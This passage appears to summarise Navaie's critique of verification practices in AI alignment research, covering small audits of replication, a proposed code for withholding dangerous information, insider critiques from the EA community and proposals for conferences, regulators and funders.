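To show the need for this, Navaie checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to refute its main claim. The sample is so small that the true rate of independent checking could be as high as about 28%, and one person classified all the papers. Navaie also describes replication as uncommon throughout AI research, so the finding doesn't show that the forums' culture is to blame. In a second audit, of eight well-known papers, Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in all four groups, but the table gives three of them scores between 0.75 and 1 out of 2.

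The code sets out how to withhold dangerous information, which Yudkowsky handled badly when he deleted Roko's post. Researchers who wanted to withhold something would have to convince a committee that included at least one independent reviewer and one outside expert. A public log would record that something had been withheld, who had approved the decision and when they would reconsider it. Anyone could appeal, and at least half of the people hearing the appeal would have to be new to the case.

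Insiders have raised similar doubts. *Against EA community received wisdom*, a post on the movement's own forum, advises effective altruists to put little or no trust in the community's leaders, the EA Forum or LessWrong, and asks whether peer review would serve them better. Its writer thinks the problem can be fixed. Navaie cites another critic, Williams (2025), who warns that deference to high-status members could "throttle paradigm-breaking ideas". Williams would rather redesign the whole system than add rules to it.

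Following such rules takes time, and a laboratory that was the only one to adopt them would fall behind its rivals. Navaie therefore wants conferences to require the evidence, regulators to write similar demands into their codes, and funders to spend 5 to 10% of their safety budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. Nobody has yet tested whether papers that follow the rules are more reliable.
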